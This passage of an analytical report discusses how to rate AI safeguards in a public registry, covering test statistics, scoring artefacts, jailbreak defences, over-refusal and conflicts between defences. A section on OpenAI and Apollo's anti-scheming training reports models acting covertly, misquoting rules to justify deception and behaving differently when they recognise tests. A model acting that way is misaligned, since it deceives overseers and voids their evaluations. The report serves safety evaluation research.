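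Funders can require reports without a new law. Bridgespan recommended that they make grant recipients submit their studies to a clearinghouse, and that evaluators list planned studies in a public register. The US Department of Education's Innovation Fund had already required all 117 of its projects to have rigorous evaluations and submit them. Such a condition is cheap and easy to enforce while the funder still owes the recipient money. It doesn't apply to vendors that pay for their own tests, which is where Wolf and colleagues found the larger effects. For AI safeguards, large customers could fill some of this gap. For example, a bank could refuse to buy a filter unless the vendor disclosed every test of the current version and allowed the bank to publish its own results.

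Registered reports change researchers' incentives. The journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results, so a null result gets published just as a success would. This gives researchers a reason to write up null results, many of which were never written up in the social science experiments. The process can be slow, though, and a six-month review may outlast the model the researchers wanted to test. Registered reports also offer little to a company that has no interest in academic papers.

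Confidential reporting suits failures that companies would otherwise hide. In US aviation, pilots and others can report safety problems to a system that NASA runs, rather than to the regulator that could punish them. Reporting promptly generally protects a person from penalties for an unintentional violation. A similar system for AI could collect failures that would embarrass a company or help attackers. But a deployer could not use confidential reports to choose between two filters, so the system's operator would have to publish summaries that gave at least the type of safeguard, the kind of failure and how often it occurred.

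Navaie proposes a compromise for research that cannot be fully public. Researchers would list what they are withholding, explain why, say who can have access and state when they will reconsider. Readers would then know that a result existed. The proposal is part of a voluntary code, and Navaie acknowledges that early adopters may be at a disadvantage. If one vendor publishes its failures and its competitors do not, customers may think its filter is the worst on the market.

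Legal protection would also make companies more willing to report failed safeguards, since such a report could become evidence in a future lawsuit. The protection should cover the report and not the underlying harm. If a bank learned that its filter let through requests for fraudulent transfers, it should be able to share that finding without weakening its legal position. It should still be liable to customers who lost money because it kept using the filter. Broader immunity would let a company avoid responsibility for a known danger simply by reporting it.

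## What makes an AI safeguard hard to rate

Even if companies reported every test they ran, a registry would still have to decide what each result applies to. This is fairly simple for a school programme such as tutoring, which is much the same in two schools and changes little from year to year. But the name of an AI safeguard can refer to a general method, such as having a second model check a chatbot's answers. It can also refer to one product that uses the method, or to that product with particular settings on one version of a chatbot. A result for one of these may not hold for the others.

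### What a rating applies to

One of the scaffolds that Gringras tested works much like the monitor the bank might add to its chatbot. A second copy of the model, given different instructions and called the "critic", reviews each draft answer for unsafe, biased, flattering or false content. The model may then revise the answer once. Across six models, the critic lowered the share of safe answers by an average of 0.8 percentage points, too little to matter. The results for individual models varied much more.

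| Model | Safe answers without the critic | Change with the critic (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +3.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +0.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −1.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −3.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −3.9 |

Llama 4 and GPT-5.2 each answered about 2,500 questions with and without the critic, so the gap of nearly 8 points between them is unlikely to be due to chance. A registry that rated critics as a method would show that they make no difference, which would mislead a bank using either model. The models differed even more with a scaffold that splits a task into parts. On the same questions about flattery, Gringras found that it lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The average change across five models was 0.4 points.

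A safeguard's performance also depends on its settings. The bank's filter might be a "guardrail model", a small AI model that sorts messages into harmless and harmful. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) gave Google's ShieldGemma-2B the same 1,445 prompts with seven different instruction templates. Its accuracy ranged from 48.6 to 69.3 per cent, while two stronger guardrail models varied by only about 1 percentage point. The larger ShieldGemma-9B was less accurate than the 2B model in the main test, so a rating for one size doesn't apply to the other.

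A result also depends on the threat model, a statement of who might cause the harm, by what means and with what resources. A filter that stops nearly every careless customer may do little against a criminal who spends a week trying to bypass it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that results depend on the scoring rule and the way testers choose their prompts too. Changing any of these can change the measured harm rate, even if the model stays the same.

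An entry for the bank's filter would therefore have to name the filter's version and settings, the chatbot model behind it, the threat model and the scoring rule. Entries this narrow would be too numerous. Twenty filters, ten chatbot models and five threat models make 1,000 combinations, and nobody will test most of them. CrimeSolutions rates broad practices as well as individual programmes, and a registry of AI safeguards could also pool its narrow entries into a result for each method. It would need to show the spread as well as the average, because the critic helped some models and made others worse, which the average alone doesn't show.

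### What a clean test can show

Suppose the vendor reports that a chatbot with its filter gave no harmful answers to 520 test prompts, the number in AdvBench, a widely used public set. If the true rate of harmful answers is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^520. The upper limit of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^520 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) = 0.57%

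At that rate, a chatbot that handled 10 million requests would give about 57,000 harmful answers. The real number could be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot rule out 57,000.

This calculation assumes that the prompts are independent and randomly sampled from the requests the chatbot will receive. It also assumes that the chatbot behaves the same way in tests as in use, and that the scoring catches every harmful answer.

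Independence often fails because people who write test prompts tend to produce many variations on one theme. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey research, in which *n* is the number of prompts, *m* is the number per theme and *ρ* is the correlation between answers on the same theme:

effective number of prompts = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

With ten prompts per theme and a within-theme correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. This approximation roughly doubles the upper limit, to 1.1 per cent.

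Asking for several answers to each prompt causes a similar problem. In its report on its Claude 2 model, Anthropic said that 4 of 328 test prompts had led to a harmful answer. Testers had collected five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and Kaur points out that the report doesn't give the number of harmful ones. A deployer needs that number to estimate how often a customer who sent similar prompts would receive a harmful answer.

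The assumption of random sampling matters even more, because if the test prompts differ from real requests, a clean result puts no upper limit on the harm rate in use, however many prompts were tested. Kaur compared two public test sets with 9,089 real user messages and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the messages. But most of those users were not trying to cause harm, so the comparison doesn't show whether the test prompts resemble real attacks.

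The value of such tests depends on how rare the harm is, and anyone can calculate that value before running the test. Kaur does not conclude that the tests are worthless.

| What a clean test would provide | Harm rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most a 5% chance of missing a harm this common | 299 prompts | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| A result ten times as likely if the true rate is half this one | 458 prompts | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |

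A test with 520 prompts is large enough to detect harms that occur once in 100 answers, but it would miss a harm that occurs once in 1,000 about 59 per cent of the time. For the rarest harms, Kaur argues that developers should stop enlarging their test sets and rely on other kinds of evidence. That conclusion depends on a limit of 100,000 independent prompts, which is set by budgets and could change.

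Kaur claims that, at a harm rate of 1 in 100, a clean result from 520 prompts is 1.4 times as strong as the evidence from a single harmful answer. Both results are reassuring, because testers would expect about five harmful answers at that rate. The claim could be misread as saying that a clean result would outweigh a failure.

The same reasoning applies to red-teaming, in which skilled testers try to make a system fail. Suppose a team beats 90 per cent of faulty filters and 10 per cent of sound ones. If the team fails to beat the bank's filter, the odds that the filter is faulty fall by a factor of nine. If the team would also have beaten 85 per cent of sound filters, the odds fall by a factor of only 1.5. Kaur's figures are illustrative, but they show why an entry should report how the same team did against a filter with a known fault. A hundred prompts also count as only one trial if the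 team adjusts each in response to the last.

A clean result does not show how much the filter contributed, because there is no comparison group. Adding one takes many more prompts. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the rate of harmful responses from 1 to 0.5 per cent, testers need about 3,700 prompts with the filter and as many without it. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. With 520 prompts in each group, the chance is about 23 per cent, so most tests of that size would fail to detect the reduction.

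### How scoring can create or reverse a finding

Gringras's study shows that results can depend heavily on the scoring rule. He collected 60,112 scored answers from the six models to questions on bias, truthfulness, flattery and refusals, asked both directly and inside each of the three scaffolds. On the refusal questions, the scores from a language-model judge agreed only weakly with those from a simpler search for refusal words (0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

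In one of the four findings that depended on the scoring method, the change in how DeepSeek's model handled borderline requests went from −14.2 points with the word search to +3.6 points with the language model. The switch also eliminated a 28.6-point fall in a measure of agreement and reduced an apparent rate of information leaks from 39.3 to 4.4 per cent. Gringras attributes the problem to long answers, in which the word search wrongly counts a model's reasoning as partial compliance.

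A word search can also hide effects. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave harmful requests to 35 open models and varied how they described the situation. The word search found 1 significant effect in 140 comparisons, while a language model scoring the same answers found 21. The direction of the error is therefore hard to predict, so a registry could not correct for it by adjusting every word-search result in the same direction. Language models also make scoring mistakes. Two of them agreed on about 95 per cent of a sample of answers from Gringras's study, but he says that blind scoring by people would be a stronger check.

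The form of the question can change which model looks safest. In a smaller experiment, Gringras gave five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The models resisted flattering the user in 33.7 per cent of multiple-choice answers and 53.3 per cent of open-ended ones. GPT-5.2 did best on the multiple-choice version and Opus 4.6 on the open-ended one. The two versions also used different scoring, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of format and scoring.

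A similar problem affects the study's main result, a fall of 7.3 points with one scaffold. That scaffold divides a question among several copies of the model and usually leaves out the multiple-choice options. When Gringras restored the options for 200 questions, four of the five models he retested regained between 40 and 91 per cent of what they had lost, and the fifth regained nothing. Some of the apparent loss of safety was therefore probably a side effect of the test. He also found a programming error that had created a false gap of 48 points, but only by reading the answers alongside their scores. A registry that kept both answers and scores would let other people find such errors and apply a different rule.

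### Public prompts and new ones

A safeguard may do well on a public test because its developer trained it on the same prompts or very similar ones. Young compared ten guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public sources and 145 that were new. The best model overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0 per cent of the public prompts correctly but 33.8 per cent of the new ones.

The two sets are not directly comparable, however. The study's totals imply that 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, and harmless prompts are easy for most guardrail models. The last two columns below, calculated from those totals, cover only the harmful prompts. They show ranges because the study does not report each model's results on the 10 harmless new prompts.

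| Guardrail model | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts | Harmful new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

With the harmless prompts excluded, Qwen3Guard's fall is just as large, but LlamaGuard-3-8B's apparent fall of 26 points almost disappears. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set, so it had little room to fall. Young reports that every model did substantially worse on new prompts, but the totals support this only for some models.

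Training on the public prompts could explain Qwen3Guard's result, but Young acknowledges that the study cannot prove it. The new prompts may instead have been harder, and their author may have favoured the kinds he expected to succeed. There were only 145 new prompts, so the margin of error is about 8 points. The prompt counts listed for each source also add up to 1,545 instead of 1,445, so at least one figure is wrong.

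Young recommends judging guardrail models mainly by how little their accuracy drops on new prompts. That would reward a model that does equally badly on old and new prompts. A deployer would learn more from the model's accuracy on new prompts and the share of harmless requests it wrongly blocks. Earlier research that Young cites found that published defences often fail once attackers adapt to them, so even a good score on new prompts may not last.

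### The anti-scheming training

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported on training meant to prevent "scheming", in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. A clearinghouse reviewing this training would ask about the theory behind it, its fidelity, the comparison and the outcome.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training a model to reason about a short set of written rules before it acts, including a ban on covert actions and a duty to report violations. The researchers hoped that a model that reasoned from principles would apply them in unfamiliar situations. This is plausible, but the training might instead teach a model to hide its scheming better, and someone who saw only the model's behaviour could not tell which had happened.

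Fidelity here means whether the model uses the rules as the researchers intended. The trained models quoted and applied the rules in their written reasoning. But The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that they sometimes cited the rules correctly and acted covertly anyway, or misquoted them to justify deception.

The comparison was strong. The researchers tested two models, o3 and o4-mini, before and after the training, using 26 evaluations with more than 180 simulated environments, which different researchers had built separately from the training environments. The evaluation was only partly independent, though. OpenAI led most of the training and Apollo led the evaluations, but Apollo also built training environments, and the two teams shared their training and test data.

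The main outcome was the rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

| Outcome | Before training | After training | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions by o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 97% |
| Covert actions by o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 97% |
| Deception in chats resembling real use | 31.4% | 14.2% | 55% |

OpenAI warns against comparing the chat result directly with the other two because it comes from a different method. Still, it is the closest of the three to ordinary use and shows the smallest improvement. Covert actions are also only a stand-in for scheming. In the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, one of the researchers described the study as covering "the easy non-adversarial case", in which nobody had prompted or trained the model to resist.

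The models' ability to recognise tests makes these results harder to interpret. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed signs of this recognition from a model's written reasoning, and rarer when they added such signs. The training also made the models recognise tests more often. Suppose a model acts covertly in 10 per cent of situations it thinks are real and never in those it thinks are tests. If training raises the share of tests it recognises from 20 to 90 per cent, the measured rate falls from 8 to 1 per cent, even though the model would behave no better in use. Nobody knows how much of the fall in the actual results is due to models recognising more tests.

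Researchers at the two organisations returned to the problem in March 2026 with *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), which reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Their term "metagaming" covers more than recognising a test. In an example from the version that OpenAI published, a model follows instructions because a monitor might catch a violation, without considering whether it is being tested.

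Recognising a test does not always make a model look safer. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study that OpenAI researchers published in November. They compared how six models responded to warnings in a test and in similar situations from real use of OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 points. The models often recognised the test but misjudged its purpose. They succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts when they correctly guessed that it was about obeying warnings, but in only 22.8 per cent when they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions. The researchers caution that the test matched real situations only approximately.

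In an experiment by Nayan and colleagues, models complied with 18.0 per cent of harmful requests on average. The rate fell to 13.2 per cent when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2 per cent when it said that the situation was real. A registry therefore could not estimate behaviour in use by subtracting a fixed amount from every test score.

A fair entry for the anti-scheming training would report a very large fall in covert actions in simulated tests and a smaller fall in deception in realistic chats. It would list the effect on scheming in real use as unknown. Better access for evaluators may help reduce that uncertainty. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports a planned pilot that would give six Apollo evaluators access to training data and unfinished versions of models. The evaluators could publish their own conclusions,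 but OpenAI could limit the supporting evidence they publish.

### Why retesting is easier than in schools

Results for AI safeguards can go out of date quickly. The Decoder reports that a model's deceptive actions increased again when the researchers followed the anti-scheming training with training aimed only at performance. A developer could undo a safeguard this way during a routine update, without changing the safeguard itself. Tests can also become outdated. OpenAI has found that newer models are better at detecting inconsistencies in simulated situations, according to Infobae, so they may identify a test as artificial when older models did not.

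Testers of AI safeguards have advantages that education researchers lack. They can give a chatbot the same prompts with and without a filter, as often as they like, and they don't lose participants the way a school trial does when pupils move away before the final test. The comparison Kaur recommends for detecting a fall from 1 to 0.5 per cent needs about 7,400 answers, and Gringras's main study scored about eight times that many. A school trial of similar precision would need thousands of pupils and at least several months, and nobody could repeat it each time the publisher revised the textbook.

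Some organisations already retest new models. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists assessments that covered scheming in Meta's Muse Spark in May 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Such assessments show whether a new model is riskier than earlier ones, but not which safeguard made the difference. To find that out, a developer would have to test the new model with and without each safeguard. This is simple for a filter but expensive for a safeguard added through training, because the developer has to train a second version of the model.

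Repeating a flawed test doesn't fix it. If a model recognises the test, running it 10,000 more times gives a more precise result that is still wrong. Developers are trying to make tests more realistic, and Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes scenarios that Anthropic based on real internal transcripts. New prompts lose their value once developers have seen them, so independent evaluators would have to keep some secret and replace them regularly.

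Because retesting many safeguards takes few resources, a registry could attach an expiry condition to each rating. For a filter on a bank's chatbot, the entry would change to "not tested on the current version" when the vendor changed the filter or the developer replaced the chatbot's model, and would stay that way until someone repeated the test. The old results should stay visible, because if the filter had worked on five successive models, the bank would have good reason to expect it to work on the sixth, and a failure would be worth investigating.

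## The adverse effects a record of AI safeguards should hold

Even if repeated tests confirm that a bank's filter stops harmful answers on the current version of its chatbot, the bank still doesn't know whether to use it. The filter may also turn away customers whose cards were stolen, slow every reply or weaken another safeguard. Different people bear these effects, and each effect needs its own measurement.

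| Adverse effect | Who bears it | What testers can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | Users with harmless requests | Share of harmless requests refused |
| Lost accuracy | Users who rely on the answers | Scores on ordinary tasks |
| Delay and cost | Users who wait and the deployer that pays | Time, computing and energy per answer |
| Unequal burden | Particular groups of users, or people the model describes | The same measures for each group separately |
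| Interference | People whom another safeguard protected | The other safeguard's results before and after |
| False assurance | People whom abandoned precautions protected | What staff and users do with and without the safeguard |

As in any test of a safeguard, each measurement needs a comparison without it.

### Eleven defences and their side effects

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured over-refusal, accuracy and cost together. It used six small open models to test 11 published defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. Some defences inspect the user's message or the model's answer. Others add safety instructions or examples to the prompt, or alter the message before the model sees it.

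To measure over-refusal, the researchers used harmless questions from two datasets. Those from Open Assistant are ordinary questions from real users, while those from XSTest only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. They used XSTest's harmful questions to measure effectiveness. A language model sorted the answers into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal, and the researchers checked 200 of its decisions by hand. The table shows averages over the six models for six of the defences, counting only full refusals of harmless questions.

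| Defence | How it works | Harmful questions not refused | Ordinary questions refused | Dangerous-sounding questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 18.5% | 2.1% | 4.5% |
| Self-Defend | Judges the request before answering | 2.3% | 26.7% | 43.3% |
| Self-Exam | Has the model check its own answer | 16.8% | 4.3% | 12.8% |
| SmoothLLM | Answers several altered copies of the request | 16.9% | 3.4% | 8.9% |
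| PPL | Blocks messages with improbable wording | 17.6% | 43.8% | 16.5% |
| Retokenization | Splits the words into unusual pieces | 21.0% | 24.6% | 19.3% |
| Self-Paraphrase | Rewords the request before answering | 26.2% | 4.2% | 4.5% |

PPL is meant to catch the strings of nonsense that automated attacks add to prompts. It refused 44 per cent of ordinary questions, perhaps because real users make typing errors and leave words out. It barely reduced harmful answers, though the harmful questions were plainly worded. Few companies could use an assistant that refused so many ordinary questions, yet Zhang and colleagues recommend rule-based defences such as PPL as often the safest default for general-purpose assistants, saying they have little effect on accuracy or cost.

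Self-Defend stopped the most harmful answers, but its side effects depended heavily on the model. On Llama 3.1, harmful answers fell from 7.5 to 1.5 per cent and refusals of ordinary questions rose only from 1.6 to 4.4 per cent. On Mistral 7B, it refused 68 per cent of ordinary questions and 81 per cent of those that sounded dangerous. A deployer might reasonably choose this defence for Llama but would probably have to reject it for Mistral.

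The test may also have been smaller than reported. The paper reports using 1,000 ordinary questions, but almost all its refusal rates match fractions of about 254 questions. If the test used only that many, the margin of error around PPL's 44 per cent is about 6 points for each model instead of 3. Registry entries should give counts as well as percentages so that readers can check the sample size.

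Zhang and colleagues report the accuracy of three of the models on maths problems, instruction-following tests and exam questions in health, law and maths. PriorityGoal, which tells the model to put safety before helpfulness, cut Llama's score on school maths problems from 81 to 8 per cent, but Mistral's only from 55 to 48 per cent. LlamaGuard, a second model that checks the answers, left those maths scores unchanged but cut Llama's score in law from 31 to 9 per cent. Some of these falls may be over-refusal measured a second time, if refused questions counted as wrong. PPL hardly changed any of the scores, presumably because exam questions use standard wording. A deployer that looked only at accuracy would have missed PPL's main side effect.

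SmoothLLM multiplied both the time and the energy per answer by about six on Llama. LlamaGuard increased the amount of text the system had to read nearly twelvefold but left the waiting time almost unchanged, so it would raise the bill for a deployer that pays by the word without customers noticing a delay.

Zhang and colleagues tested each defence alone. They write in their ethical statement that their recommendations favour stronger combinations of defences, but they have no results for any combination.

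### Adverse effects, accepted costs and plain failure

PPL did not make harmful answers much rarer, and the registry should record this as a null result. The refusals of ordinary questions are an adverse effect on the people who asked them and need a separate field.

When Self-Paraphrase was applied to Llama, the share of harmful questions that the model did not refuse rose from 7.5 to 31.5 per cent. A registry should list this increase as a harm, even though Self-Paraphrase rarely led to refusals of harmless questions.

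An accepted cost is one that the deployer knew about in advance and chose to bear. A sixfold computing bill from SmoothLLM would be an accepted cost if the bank knew to expect it and used SmoothLLM anyway, but an unwelcome side effect if the bank discovered it after launch. The bank can accept a higher bill for itself, but its customers have no say in how long they wait. A registry therefore cannot label an effect "accepted" for every deployer. It should record how large each effect is and who bears it, and let deployers decide what they will tolerate.

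### When a small error rate is too high

An error rate of 1 per cent sounds low, but it can affect far more people than the safeguard stops. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that one request in 10,000 to the bank's chatbot is harmful, and that the filter catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful and 999,900 are harmless:

harmful requests stopped = 100 × 0.90 = 90

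harmless requests blocked = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

The filter blocks about 111 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops.

This ratio depends on the share of requests that are harmful as well as on the filter. If one request in 100 were harmful, the same filter would stop 9,000 harmful requests and block 9,900 harmless ones, or 1.1 harmless requests blocked for each harmful one stopped. A registry should therefore publish the two error rates, so that deployers can calculate the ratio using their own estimates of that share.

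The filter may still be worth using if the harm is grave. Let *H* be the average damage prevented by stopping a harmful request and *C* the average cost of blocking a harmless one. The filter does more good than harm when:

90 × *H* > 9,999 × *C*, or *H* > 111 × *C*

If a wrongly blocked customer loses $2 worth of time, the filter is worth using only if it prevents more than $222 of damage for each harmful request it stops. It would be worth using against fraudulent transfers of $5,000, but not against rude answers. For a chatbot that might help someone build a biological weapon, the damage prevented, *H*, could be large enough to justify a much worse ratio of wrongly blocked customers to harmful requests stopped.

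But *H* is an average that has to include the harmful requests that would have caused no loss. If only 1 in 100 would have led to a $5,000 loss, *H* is $50 and the filter is no longer worthwhile. *C* can also be much higher than $2 for a customer who is trying to report a stolen card.

The bank could reduce *C* by sending blocked requests to its staff instead of refusing them. Checking all 10,089 at a minute each would take about 168 hours. Customers would eventually get their answers, but they would have to wait, and the bank would have to pay for the staff time.

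### When one safeguard weakens another

Companies often need several safeguards at once, and adding one can undo another. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) describes how this can happen to watermarks, hidden responses that let a developer recognise stolen copies of its model. Developers often create a watermark by training the model to give a strange response to a particular pattern, the same technique attackers use to plant a "backdoor". Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist manipulated inputs, weakens the model's response to these patterns and can remove the watermark. The developer may then be unable to prove that someone stole the model.

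Duddu and colleagues trace conflicts to two causes. The later defence may remove a weakness that the earlier one relies on, as with the watermark, or it may overwrite the earlier defence's changes. They used these causes to develop a short series of questions for predicting whether two defences will conflict. This method correctly predicted seven of eight results from earlier research. A simpler rule, that defences are compatible if developers apply them at different stages, correctly predicted four.

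They then tested 30 new pairs. Their method's predictions had a balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates for compatible and conflicting pairs, of 86 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for the simpler rule. They used small models that classify pictures of clothes and faces, so the method may work less well for chatbots.

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, looked for conflicts in language models. They took six models and six training methods, two each for safety, privacy and fairness, and applied the methods in pairs, one after the other. This gave 144 combinations, counting each order separately. They then calculated how much of the first defence's benefit the second had undone:

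share undone = (risk after both − risk after the first) ÷ (risk before either − risk after the first)

After safety training, a small Llama model gave harmful answers to 46.7 per cent of test prompts. Training it to forget private data then raised the rate to 51.0 per cent, which undid 23 per cent of the improvement from safety training.

In 57 of the 144 combinations, the second defence reduced the risk it targeted but weakened the first defence. The effect was small in 19 of the 57, where the second defence undid less than 5 per cent of the earlier benefit. Some of these cases could be due to chance, because Meng and colleagues trained each combination only once. In ten others, the second defence undid more than half of the benefit. One type of safety training followed a fairness defence in 12 combinations and weakened it in all of them, undoing between 19 and 72 per cent of its benefit.

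The order of the safeguards also mattered. On the small Llama model, another method of removing private data undid 31 per cent of the benefit of earlier safety training. When the safety training came second, it slightly improved the privacy result. An entry for a safeguard added through training should therefore list the safeguards already in place and the order in which the developer added them.

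None of these experiments combined a chatbot filter with a separate monitor, which is the combination the bank is considering. The bank could test for interference by comparing four versions of its chatbot: one with neither safeguard, one with only the filter, one with only the monitor, and one with both.

A single defence can also create a risk it was not designed to address. *Amulet* (2025), a software library for testing such effects, distinguishes them from conflicts between defences and covers both. For example, adversarial training can make it easier to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023, *SoK*). This could expose someone whose medical records helped train a model, even if the model had no other defence.

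### Unequal burdens and false assurance

In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) measured how often defences change risks they were not meant to address. They tested 32 defended models against the originals, which gave 166 usable comparisons. The untargeted risk rose significantly in 83 of these and fell significantly in 45. If the defences had no side effects, about eight comparisons would show a significant change by chance.

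Retraining a model for any purpose might change its behaviour, so in four of the cases the researchers also retrained models on maths problems as a comparison. In one case, a privacy defence increased compliance with harmful requests by 35 per cent, while the maths training reduced it by 6 per cent. In all four, the maths training reduced the risk or raised it by less than the defence did. Such a control would help a registry distinguish a safeguard's side effects from those of a routine update.

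One safety defence increased a Mistral model's agreement with stereotypes by 155.5 per cent, which would harm the people those stereotypes describe. Safeguards that look for anything unusual can also treat groups unequally. Duddu and colleagues cite research showing that filters for suspicious training data may remove too many records from minority groups, which makes the resulting model more biased.

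A chatbot filter could have a similar problem with customers who write in a second language, and an average would hide it. If these customers send 5 per cent of the messages, and the filter wrongly blocks 4 per cent of theirs and 0.84 per cent of everyone else's, the overall rate is still 1 per cent. Zhang and colleagues used only English test questions, so their refusal rates give little idea of how the defences would treat people who write in other languages. They also point out that refusing medical or legal questions may especially harm people who have nowhere else to ask.

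The defended Mistral model also shows how a test can give false assurance. Its responses to direct requests for private information did not change significantly, but it leaked 60 per cent more email addresses than the original model when given prompts designed to extract them from its training data. A small Llama model with the same type of defence did 31 per cent better on direct requests but leaked 13 per cent more email addresses. A company that tested the Llama model only with direct requests would have concluded that it had become safer.

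People may also relax other precautions because they trust the safeguard. Meng and colleagues measured models, not people, so their results do not show how often this happens. The bank could find out by telling a random half of its payment staff that a filter has already screened the requests they review. It could then mix in some fake fraudulent requests and compare how many each group catches. If the group told about the filter misses more, more fraud might get through overall than the filter's error rate suggests.

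### Naming harms before a test begins

Vendors can report side effects as selectively as benefits, or not measure them at all. Researchers also have some reason not to look for side effects. Youqian Zhang, who called for more research on defences, notes that work on a defence is harder to publish when researchers have to show that the defence has no harmful trade-offs.

Researchers can counter this by naming in advance the harms they will measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends listing plausible ways an intervention could fail when designing a study. It also recommends deciding beforehand which groups to compare, based on characteristics such as skill and experience with AI, and recruiting enough people to detect differences between them. The guidelines cover trials that compare people given access to AI with others. They would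 suit the test of the bank's payment staff, and the same preparation would work for a test of the filter alone.

The bank's list might include wrongly blocked reports of stolen cards, with a limit of 0.5 per cent. By the approximation used earlier for rare injuries, the bank would need to test about 600 such reports and find none blocked to be reasonably confident that the rate is within the limit.

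The guidelines also recommend a stricter significance threshold for claims of new effects, 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. A registry should not apply this threshold to warnings, because high burdens of proof already leave some harmful programmes unflagged. No one has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

Medicine has more experience than the AI field in reporting harms. Researchers who follow SPIRIT, a standard for planning clinical trials, state beforehand how they will collect reports of adverse events. Those who follow CONSORT, a standard for publishing the results, report the important harms in each trial group. Researchers record adverse events even when the treatment doesn't seem to be the cause, then compare the groups. A registry of AI safeguards could require counts of complaints, refusals and errors with and without each safeguard.

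Medicine also separates how serious an adverse event is from how often it occurs. ClinicalTrials.gov requires the trials it covers to report all serious adverse events, but less serious ones only if they affect more than 5 per cent of a group. AI safeguards would need a much lower threshold. The filter in the base-rate example blocks 9,999 harmless requests in every million, which is about 1 per cent and would go unreported under a 5 per cent threshold.

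A list made in advance will miss some harms, so drug regulators keep collecting reports after they approve a medicine. A registry could do the same for safeguards by accepting reports from users and deployers after launch. Like incident databases, these reports could not show how often a harm occurs. But if several banks reported that a filter was blocking customers whose cards had been stolen, the registry could add that harm to the list for the next test.

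## What existing AI databases, indexes and leaderboards record

As of 7 October 2026, no public registry appears to collect tests of AI safeguards and rate each safeguard on the results. The closest match by name is a wiki page, *Intervention Effectiveness Matrix*. It estimates how much money broad lines of work, such as red-teaming, receive and comments on whether that is enough. For example, it describes training models on human feedback or written principles as potentially overfunded at $18 million. This is an opinion about research priorities and would not help the bank choose a filter.

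Other public records contain part of what the bank needs. Most list proposals, opinions, accidents or company-wide grades. A few leaderboards measure individual defences, but only against a narrow range of attacks.

### A list of 831 proposed measures

The bank might start with the AI Risk Mitigation Database, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere compiled. To build it, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025, *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*) began with documents they knew, followed up the references and searched for work by prominent authors and organisations. This gave them 13 widely discussed documents from 2023 to 2025, from which they extracted 831 measures. They sorted these into four categories and 23 subcategories, except for 16 that did not fit any, such as "avoiding hype".

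The researchers had planned to leave much of this work to language models. According to the database's launch post, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), the models missed some measures, merged others and occasionally invented one, so people went back through the documents and checked the entries by hand. A registry that used language models to keep up with new studies would need similar checks, and an invented test result would do more damage than an invented proposal.

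Most of the entries concern how organisations behave, with 295 on operational processes, 248 on governance and 171 on transparency. Only 101 are technical or security measures, the category that includes the bank's filter. Nine of those concern model alignment, where the anti-scheming training would belong.

These counts are of proposed measures, and they depend heavily on how finely each document divides its advice. Two government publications, one American and one British, supplied 373 of the 831 measures. Another ten came from a California bill that the governor vetoed. Many entries do not specify which risk they address. Saeri and colleagues state that their taxonomy does not evaluate effectiveness, cost or interactions between measures.

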